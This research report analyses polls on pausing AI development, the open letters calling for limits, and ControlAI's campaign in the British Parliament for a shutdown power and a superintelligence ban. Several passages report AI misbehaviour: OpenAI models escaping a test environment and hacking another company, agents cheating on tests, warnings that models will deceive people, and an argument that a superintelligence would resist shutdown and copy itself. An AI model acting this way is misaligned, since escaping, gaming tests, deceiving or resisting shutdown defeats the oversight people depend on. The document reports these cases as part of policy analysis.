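There seems to be no published Canadian poll about a pause. The closest is a survey of 1,803 adults conducted on May 7–11, 2026 by the Angus Reid Institute, a nonprofit pollster. Respondents chose whether Canadian governments "must heavily regulate AI and tech companies, even if it slows development" or should leave technology companies to regulate themselves. The institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) reports that 68% chose heavy regulation, 16% chose self-regulation, and 16% were unsure.

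Unlike most questions about regulation, this question mentioned a drawback. But it offered only heavy regulation or no government role, with no option for light regulation. Conservative voters chose heavy regulation by 52% to 30%, and Liberal voters by 84% to 5%. Support was higher in a poll that didn't mention a drawback. In August 2025, the polling firm Leger found that 85% of 1,518 Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use (North Shore News' *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI*).

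The Angus Reid Institute found that 74% of Canadians think no government can regulate AI quickly enough to keep pace. Some of them might support a pause because they expect the rules to always be out of date, while others might oppose one because they expect governments to fail at enforcing it too.

Canadians have firmer views on data centres. Nearly two-thirds want their provinces to limit large ones, but their main concerns are water use and electricity costs (Kervin, 2026, *Canadians aren't sold on the data centre boom*). In the Angus Reid survey, 68% opposed a large AI data centre within a few blocks of their home, yet 46% said Canada needs its own AI infrastructure and only 25% said this didn't matter. As in the United States, people can therefore oppose a local data centre without wanting less computing power. The federal government is spending billions on AI and data centres, even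 though Canadians in another poll named AI among the greatest threats to the country (LeBrun, 2026, *Federal Budget Announces Billions to Boost AI and Build Data Centres*).

### Germany

In September 2026, after the company heads' warnings, a poll found that a large majority of Germans supported slowing AI development. The Protestant news agency epd reported it under the headline *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), or "Large majority for a pause in AI development". But the article describes support for a slowdown ("Verlangsamung"), so the poll isn't good evidence that Germans want a halt.

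Two surveys by Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, show that Germans have mixed attitudes toward AI. In November 2026, Bitkom reported that 92% wanted an emergency off-switch for all AI systems and almost half feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Most still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk (Bitkom, *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit*, 2026). Bitkom's members sell AI, so it has an interest in reporting optimism about the technology, but not in reporting fear of extinction.

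Bitkom's *KI macht Spaß* (2026) reports that 42% of respondents in a May survey of 1,003 people aged 16 and over said they would rather live in a world without AI. This more likely expresses a mood than a literal wish, because the question proposed no law. Taken literally, it goes further than support for a pause, which would leave today's products in place.

### Why risk and regulation can't stand in for a pause

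Almost half of Germans fear extinction from AI, and in Britain support for a safety regime was 27 points higher than support for a ban. People who agree that AI is dangerous may still want different responses, such as a pause, an off-switch, strict testing, or their own country getting the technology first.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides some evidence for that last possibility. It reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five EU countries, including Germany and France. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, ranging from decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that some respondents may regard risky military AI as a strategic necessity.

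The survey shows that support for restraint can't be inferred from worry alone. It doesn't show that worried people oppose a pause on frontier AI, because military use of AI is a different subject. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, so respondents did favor limits when the survey described a specific use.

Questions about regulation have a similar problem. Someone who agrees that "AI requires regulation" may be thinking of mandatory labels or a ten-year halt.

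### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) make the most careful comparison of what people want from AI rules, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from online panels, at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Quotas for age, gender and education brought each sample closer to the national population.

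The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented packages whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice. Every proposal had three features:

- its purpose, either to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen technological innovation in AI
- who would develop it, either government authorities or technology firms
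- where it would apply, either nationally or internationally

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They picked one from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Before each set of three, they read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

Across all countries, respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference for safety in direct comparisons, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the gap implies that respondents chose safety about 60% of the time. The gaps on the other two features were roughly a quarter as large, which implies that respondents chose international rules over national ones about 53% of the time when a pair offered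 both.

In the separate question on regulation, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". The table gives each country's average, followed by the preferences from the experiment.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
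| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

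The last column is discouraging for supporters of a global pause. Any global limit would need China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, and those are the two countries where people showed no preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where public preferences also reflect a country's competitive position. These answers may not predict opinion on a treaty, however, because respondents chose between international and national regulation without hearing what either would achieve. Someone who generally prefers national rules might make an exception for a danger that crosses borders. Across the seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

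The experiment did not compare strict rules with light ones, and none of its proposals offered a pause. A proposal to strengthen safety could mean anything from warning labels to a halt. All the proposals concerned uses of AI, not the training of more capable models. The researchers conclude that the policies of the major powers are out of step with what citizens want. The data support this for the United States, which the researchers describe as favouring innovation and self-regulation. But the preference for safety was 60–40, so a large minority disagreed, and the result is weak evidence of how much innovation the majority would give up.

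### Reading surveys from China

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, even though they tend to be optimistic about it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of earlier research, notes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

Differences in how people use rating scales may explain part of this. Chinese respondents rated every type of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, including the types they liked least, and Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to a difference in response style. The same habit could have raised the 5.59. A forced choice removes this effect because nobody can rate both options highly, and on that measure the Chinese preference for safety was among the weakest. If people in China had no preference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7%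 of the time. The preference was statistically significant without the survey weights, so it is probably real but small.

Political limits on surveys in China are harder to correct for. Foreign-backed social surveys there need official approval, and respondents may hesitate to criticise the government to a stranger. In the experiment, respondents in China preferred government authorities over technology firms more strongly than those in any other country. It is impossible to tell from the survey whether they trust the government more or thought this was the safer answer. A question about a pause would be even harder to interpret, because the Chinese state promotes AI development. Respondents might oppose a pause out of loyalty to that policy, or support one because they assume the government would order it.

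The sample came from online panels, which miss people who are rarely online. Among the Chinese respondents, 46% were highly educated and only 11% had low incomes. Dynata's weights corrected for age, gender and education, but not for income or whether people live in a city or a village.

India's sample had these last problems too. It was even more educated than China's, at 58%, and Dynata counted some respondents up to 17 times to make up for the missing ones. More than half of the Indian respondents failed a demanding attention check, compared with 31% in China and 43% in the United States. Restricting the analysis to people who passed did not substantively change the main results, so inattention doesn't explain them.

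### Whether expected benefits reduce support

If people support limits mainly because they expect little from AI, support should be lower in countries that are more optimistic about it. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries between March 20 and April 3, 2026. It reports that people in emerging economies in Asia-Pacific and South America tend to see AI as an opportunity, while Europeans and North Americans are more reserved. The experiment's results partly fit this pattern. The preference for safety was weakest in China and India and strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, but agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China and lowest in India. Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of optimism from the effects of income, politics and how people tend to answer surveys.

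Comparisons between individuals are more informative. In the experiment, people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity, and so did people who expected AI to affect them badly. But the survey put "always an opportunity" and "always a risk" at opposite ends of one scale, so respondents couldn't say that they expected both large benefits and large risks, and the views of people who expect both would be the most interesting on a pause.

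People who use AI also tend to have a better opinion of it. In Britain, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk, compared with 26% of weekly users, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025). In Bitkom's May survey, 58% of Germans who don't use AI would prefer a world without it, compared with 32% of users. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like it may use it more.

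Although 77% of German users said they enjoy using AI, 32% said they wish it didn't exist, so at least 9% must hold both views. Expecting or receiving benefits from AI probably lowers support for limits but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether support survives a rival that won't stop

None of these surveys told respondents that another country would continue after theirs stopped, although that is the most common objection to a pause. ControlAI's polls can be compared indirectly on this point. In 2023 respondents judged an international treaty, under which other countries would presumably stop too, and in 2025 they judged a prohibition that ControlAI describes without mentioning a treaty. Support was 60% both times. This suggests that Britons don't care a great deal about whether other countries join, but the evidence is weak because the polls were 15 months apart and the questions differed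 in other ways.

In 2024, Public First asked Britons to weigh their country's technological leadership against responsible development, and ITIF reports that views were divided. That result is much less favorable to supporters of limits than a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 Americans preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. Neither question was about halting AI development.

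A pollster could test the objection properly by describing the same pause to everyone and telling a random half of the sample that China, or the United States, would not pause. The difference in support between the two halves would show how far it depends on the other country stopping.

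## Open letters by scientists and former officials

Scientists, former officials and AI company staff have published four prominent appeals about AI development since 2023. Former officials and scientists signed the strongest, a demand to prohibit superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the mildest, a request for the means to slow AI development later. None has led to a pause, a compute cap or a prohibition.

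| Date | Organiser | Demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | All AI labs should stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000, including AI researchers and business leaders |
| September 2025 | The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Governments should agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 | Over 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations |
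| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe and the public accepts it | 71,390 by July 2026 |
| July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | 1,134 at launch, later over 1,300 |

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers warned of AI-generated propaganda, mass automation of jobs and a loss of control over civilisation. They included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

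No major lab paused. The Decoder, in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thinks the letter did some harm. He writes that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted to stop in 2023. He declined to sign at the time but was glad the letter existed, and now calls that reaction a mistake. His view that the letter did harm is one participant's impression and would be hard to test.

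In his view the letter also weakened a better statement, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published two months later. In a single sentence, its signers called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Ted Lieu, a serving US congressman. It committed them to no particular policy, which probably made it easier to sign.

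### Red lines by the end of 2026

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2025. Its supporters included ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. They wanted governments to agree on things AI must never do, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

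The organisers suggested some red lines, such as bans on AI that designs biological weapons, conducts mass surveillance or impersonates people, but left the choice to governments. That probably helped them get signatures from people who would have disagreed about a specific list. It also gave diplomats only 15 months to agree on the red lines, which was the hardest part of the work.

By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had reached no such agreement. The United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI in September, and six AI companies had signed a White House accord in October, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. But a dialogue doesn't prohibit anything, and an accord between companies and one government isn't an international agreement. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it bans certain uses of AI in 27 countries,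 but it entered into force more than a year before the call, so it wasn't a response.

On October 13, 2026, more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for a narrower measure, an international body to standardise how developers contain their models during testing. Developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure to this body, which would eventually publish the reports. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) notes that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a similar body, a "technology stability board" that would also regulate testing and the release of models. Solomon's board could in principle enforce red lines, while the scientists' body would mainly set standards and keep records.

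### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signers set no date for lifting the prohibition and did not specify who would judge whether the conditions are met.

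More than 800 people had signed the statement when the institute released it. The count was 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about it and 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō had collected on the same petition. Anyone could sign, so the best-known signers are more informative than the total. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

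The signers had different long-term goals. Bengio wrote about what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and said researchers must first learn to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore agreed. Both groups can support a conditional prohibition for now, but they might disagree about lifting it if scientists ever declared superintelligence safe.

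### Which officials signed

The best-known former officials had worked in defence or national security. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names most of those below, and Mowshowitz adds Joe Crowley.

| Signatory | Office held |
|---|---|
| Mike Mullen | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest US military post, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama |
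| Susan Rice | National security adviser to Obama |
| Jon Wolfsthal | Special assistant to Obama and a senior director on the staff of the National Security Council |
| Mark Beall | Director of AI strategy and policy at the US Department of Defense |
| Steve Bannon | White House chief strategist in Donald Trump's first term |
| Joe Crowley | Member of the US House of Representatives |
| Mary Robinson | President of Ireland |

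Bannon's signature belongs to a wider alliance of populists, religious conservatives and progressives. British former ministers have also joined a separate campaign in Parliament.

These people have different expertise. Mullen retired in 2011, long before models like GPT-4 existed, so his signature is better evidence of how a senior commander weighs a large, uncertain danger than of what AI can do. Beall worked directly on military AI, and he warned in his comment that superintelligence without safeguards would be "power without moral restraint".

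Mowshowitz lists Don Beyer, a serving Democratic congressman from Virginia, as a signer of the statement. Beyer's comment is more cautious than the statement. He wrote that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger" of superintelligence, and did not mention a prohibition.

Few serving officials joined the former ones, and none of the former officials quoted in the announcement explains why. One reason is probably that a serving official's signature can look like government policy. Wolfsthal wrote that AI as capable and lethal as humanity "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know it cannot escape human control. If a current director at the National Security Council published that sentence, reporters would ask the White House whether it planned to stop OpenAI. Military custom also keeps serving US officers out of public disputes over policy, though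 it no longer restrains Mullen to the same degree. Former officials also will never have to write the definitions or explain the costs to Congress.

Serving politicians also speak out, but they tend to ask for less or use other means. Lieu signed a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy. On September 3, 2026, five state legislators urged AI companies to slow down after reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). Companies can ignore such a request. Members of Congress who want a ban can introduce a bill, as Sanders and Casar did, so their absence from a petition doesn't show that they oppose it.

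The difference may also be smaller than it looks. There are far more living former officials than serving ones, and the institute had good reason to promote the most famous. Nobody has published how many of either group it asked or how many refused.

### Chinese scientists

Chinese researchers also signed the October 2025 statement, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner. Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, leads an AI research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

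Yao has some influence beyond the university. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Yao as one of several senior figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, through which Chinese experts take part in international discussions of AI safety. Another is Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

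Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both of the main 2023 statements. He told the UN Security Council that humans have not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In February 2026 a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed him about superintelligence and why safety should come first. The state-owned China Daily printed excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026), under a headline ending "Better slow than sorry", and noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

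The interview suggests that Chinese scientists can argue for restraint in official media, but it doesn't show that the government agrees with them. Neither they nor Mullen can commit their governments to anything by signing an open letter.

### Objections to the October 2025 statement

The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, who had left a White House policy job a few months earlier. Mowshowitz quotes the exchange that followed between Ball and several supporters of the statement.

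Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. His objection is reasonable, because an inspector can check a worker's age, while nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will be superintelligent. Tegmark's comparison still works as a defence of a petition, which can state an aim and leave the drafting to legislators, but it gives them little help with that drafting.

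The institute has defined superintelligence inconsistently. Hardin's announcement describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's introduction uses "essentially all". A model that outperformed everyone at mathematics, programming and writing but was poor at planning and persuasion might meet the first definition but not the second. Companies might build AI that meets the first definition years before they build AI that meets the second.

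Signers also disagreed about whether they had asked for a ban. In the same announcement, Tegmark says that "experts want to ban it", while Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. If developers can't meet that requirement fairly soon, it would work like the ban Tegmark describes.

Ball said his main concern was the condition about proving safety, because he didn't understand how existing research could continue under it. He would have stayed silent if the signers had asked the world never to build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the condition was a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable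 level. Scientists would then have to agree on what level is acceptable, and they may never do so.

The second condition, "strong public buy-in", has a similar problem. Americans' support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll changed by 42 points depending on the alternative offered, so whoever wrote the question could largely decide whether the condition was met. Tegmark's summary that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" counts everyone in that poll who did not choose the fastest option.

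Ball argued that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a global body strong enough to prevent this would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, which was the closest thing to an official American response. Mowshowitz objected that the signers had not asked to stop ordinary AI. He added that Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon, and that if Krishnan was right, the prohibition would barely affect companies for years.

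Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, defended the statement's lack of detail. He argued that people must first show publicly that many of them share a concern, and can then work out specific plans. He also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Specific plans now exist, including an agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, but that agreement's inspections and research limits also raise Ball's worry about concentrated power. Supporters have to argue that these powers are less dangerous than superintelligence, which the statement's signers did not have to do.

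Another common objection is that a ban would help rivals. This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but none of the four appeals asks for that. Tristan Harris, a campaigner against harmful technology who signed the October statement, argued that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something it can't control. To show that the two can agree, he said that President Xi had personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. This is a weak precedent because neither country had to give up a profitable industry, and both may have intended to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons anyway.

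### An appeal from inside the companies

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) include people with power over AI development: Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety. Critics could also dismiss earlier signers because they lacked this power. Few signers of the 2023 pause letter, for example, ran a leading lab.

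The signers published the letter on July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

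Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the letter did not call for a stop, or even an immediate slowdown. Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Because these comments were personal, the number of signatures measures support for having the option of a slowdown, not for using it.

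Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list, copied on the first day, in which 267 of the 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Employees may have feared for their jobs or their standing with colleagues, although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. If people hesitate to sign such a mild statement even when their employer supports it, serving officials have more reason to hesitate over a prohibition their government opposes.

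Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued publicly on the same day that preaching doom and centralising control over AI was the greater danger, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Other critics suspected that leading companies had lost ground and wanted regulators to change the rules. Self-interest may explain some of the corporate support, since a coordinated slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead. It explains less well why hundreds of researchers at four competing companies signed, since any given rule would presumably hurt some of those companies.

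The US government had less reason to welcome the request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes building AI infrastructure as the most expensive bet of its kind in history, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to it. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) included supportive replies from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from the government. When company heads went further in September and asked for an actual slowdown, the White House refused.

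## The campaign for binding limits in the British Parliament

Few serving officials signed the open letters, but in Britain more than 125 serving legislators have asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. More than 70 MPs and peers have asked for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI, the group behind the British polls on smarter-than-human AI, ran the appeal for regulation and published the appeal for a ban. The government has refused to back the ban and has not introduced the AI law that Labour promised before it won the 2024 election.

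| Date | What supporters asked for | Supporters | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2024 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | Over 125 legislators, about three-quarters of them at Westminster | No AI bill |
| March 2026 | A power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency (amendment NC12) | Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs | The Commons did not add it to the cyber security bill |
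| September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence in Britain and a push for a global one | Over 70 MPs and peers | The government refused its support |

### How ControlAI recruits legislators

ControlAI mostly approaches legislators directly instead of building public pressure first. lgonza, a member of an allied group called Torchbearer Community, describes the method in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written with a co-author. It has five steps:

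1. An adviser contacts a legislator, usually without an introduction.
2. The adviser briefs the legislator on the risk of extinction from AI, in person or online.
3. The adviser asks the legislator to sign a short statement.
4. The legislator takes a public position, at a minimum by appearing on ControlAI's list of supporters.
5. Supporters use parliamentary procedure, for example by asking for a debate or proposing an amendment.

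About three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 staff did this work in Britain as full-time advisers. They started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By May 5, 2026, they had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures: 93 from Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI says it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

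Of the legislators who took a meeting and did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. That is impressive for a cold approach, although legislators who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 legislators probably signed by email or before their meeting, and some of them may have already agreed with ControlAI. Members of the public also sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures.

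On December 9, 2025, ControlAI announced that the campaign had more than 100 supporters (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*). The campaign had gained roughly eight supporters a month in its first year, and it gained roughly five a month from then until May 2026. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put the total at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* Growth may have slowed because the advisers had turned to drafting legislation, or because the legislators who were easiest to persuade had already signed.

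lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that it was among the fastest and cheapest. The post discloses a conflict of interest, since some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The number of signatures is easy to believe because ControlAI publishes the names. But about 46 MPs is only 7% of the House of Commons. In the 2000s Friends of the Earth persuaded 412 MPs, or 64%, to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI is a long way from that kind of majority.

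### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long. Signatories note that AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They praise specialised AI for science and medicine, and warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

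The request falls well short of a pause. Mandatory safety tests backed by fines would satisfy it, and companies that passed the tests could go on building more capable models. The request also closely follows Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as a Labour supporter of the campaign recalls in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. lgonza rates the commitment ControlAI asks for as "high". This seems generous for a Labour MP, because signing meant asking the government to do what their party had already promised voters.

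The signatories include several former ministers:

- Viscount Camrose, former minister for AI
- Des Browne (Lord Browne of Ladyton), former defence secretary
- Sir John Whittingdale, former culture secretary
- Anneliese Dodds, former development minister
- Zac Goldsmith (Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park), former environment minister

Camrose's signature is the most informative because he was once responsible for the government's AI policy. The signatories include Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Green members, as well as Scottish and Welsh nationalists.

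The statement's supporters differ on what else they want. Browne (2026), in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. The LabourList article calls for Parliament to make pursuing it illegal. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. She worries about Britain's dependence on American and Chinese models. Someone with those priorities might support a global ban on superintelligence and still oppose any slowdown that held back British companies.

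### The emergency shutdown amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, made the first attempt to put the campaign's aims into law. On March 18, 2026, he and 11 co-sponsors proposed a new clause, NC12, for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the clause. The co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Welsh nationalist and an independent. The bill was likely to pass because it was a government bill, and any clause that MPs added would probably have become law with it.

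Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government could have given a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, if three conditions held:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network
- an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this
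- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life

Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, maintain a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report what happened and fix it before restarting. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If the government enforced operators' duties itself, for example by closing a building, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

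The clause wouldn't have slowed AI development in normal times, since a company could have trained any model it liked until an emergency occurred. It also covered only AI systems "used or deployed", which it defined as available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Read literally, that excludes a model still in testing. Sobel later cited the escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment as a reason for his amendment. If the same thing had happened in a British data centre, the minister might not have been able to use the power.

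ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the clause's definition of superintelligence could be the first in law. The clause mentions superintelligence only in a list of topics for a report that ministers would publish every six months, so the definition would have had no effect on anyone trying to build it.

The Commons debated NC12 on June 16, 2026, along with more than a dozen other proposed clauses. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the debate. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, spoke mainly about retailers, American cloud companies and Chinese components. The kill switches that several MPs mentioned were hidden ones in imported devices and buses.

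MPs voted on only three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). One, which would have required a strategy on dependence on foreign technology, lost by 77 to 255 despite support from several parties. An amendment without government backing therefore had little chance. NC12 was not added to the bill, and in July Sobel asked the House of Lords to take it up in the autumn.

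### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel acknowledged the limits of a shutdown power in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, arguing that a superintelligence would resist shutdown and copy itself, so nobody could control it once it existed. He announced a bill to stop anyone from building one in Britain, and introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

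ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses rather than by how it compares with humans at cognitive tasks. The term covers any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The bill would therefore allow a system that made brilliant discoveries in mathematics but couldn't threaten the state, but it might ban one that was mediocre at most things but could disable the police and army by hacking them. This definition avoids arguments about what counts as a cognitive task, but it is hard to apply before a system exists, because developers and courts would have to predict what the system could do to an army.

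The draft would make it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop a superintelligence, or to deploy or operate one. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would have to order the destruction of the models involved. Developers couldn't defend themselves by showing that they meant to do good or had followed a voluntary safety code.

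To catch development early, ControlAI included restrictions on three kinds of "precursor":

- **Compute.** Major suppliers would record who uses their AI computing power, how much, and for what purpose as far as they know. They would report large users to the government.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies such as biological weapons without human direction.
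- **Automated AI research.** Intentionally building AI that does a substantial part of AI research with material autonomy would be a crime, with the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

The draft sets no cap on compute. But if a dangerous AI capability approached a level that threatened national security, a minister could order a developer to stop an activity or restrict its use of compute for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule.

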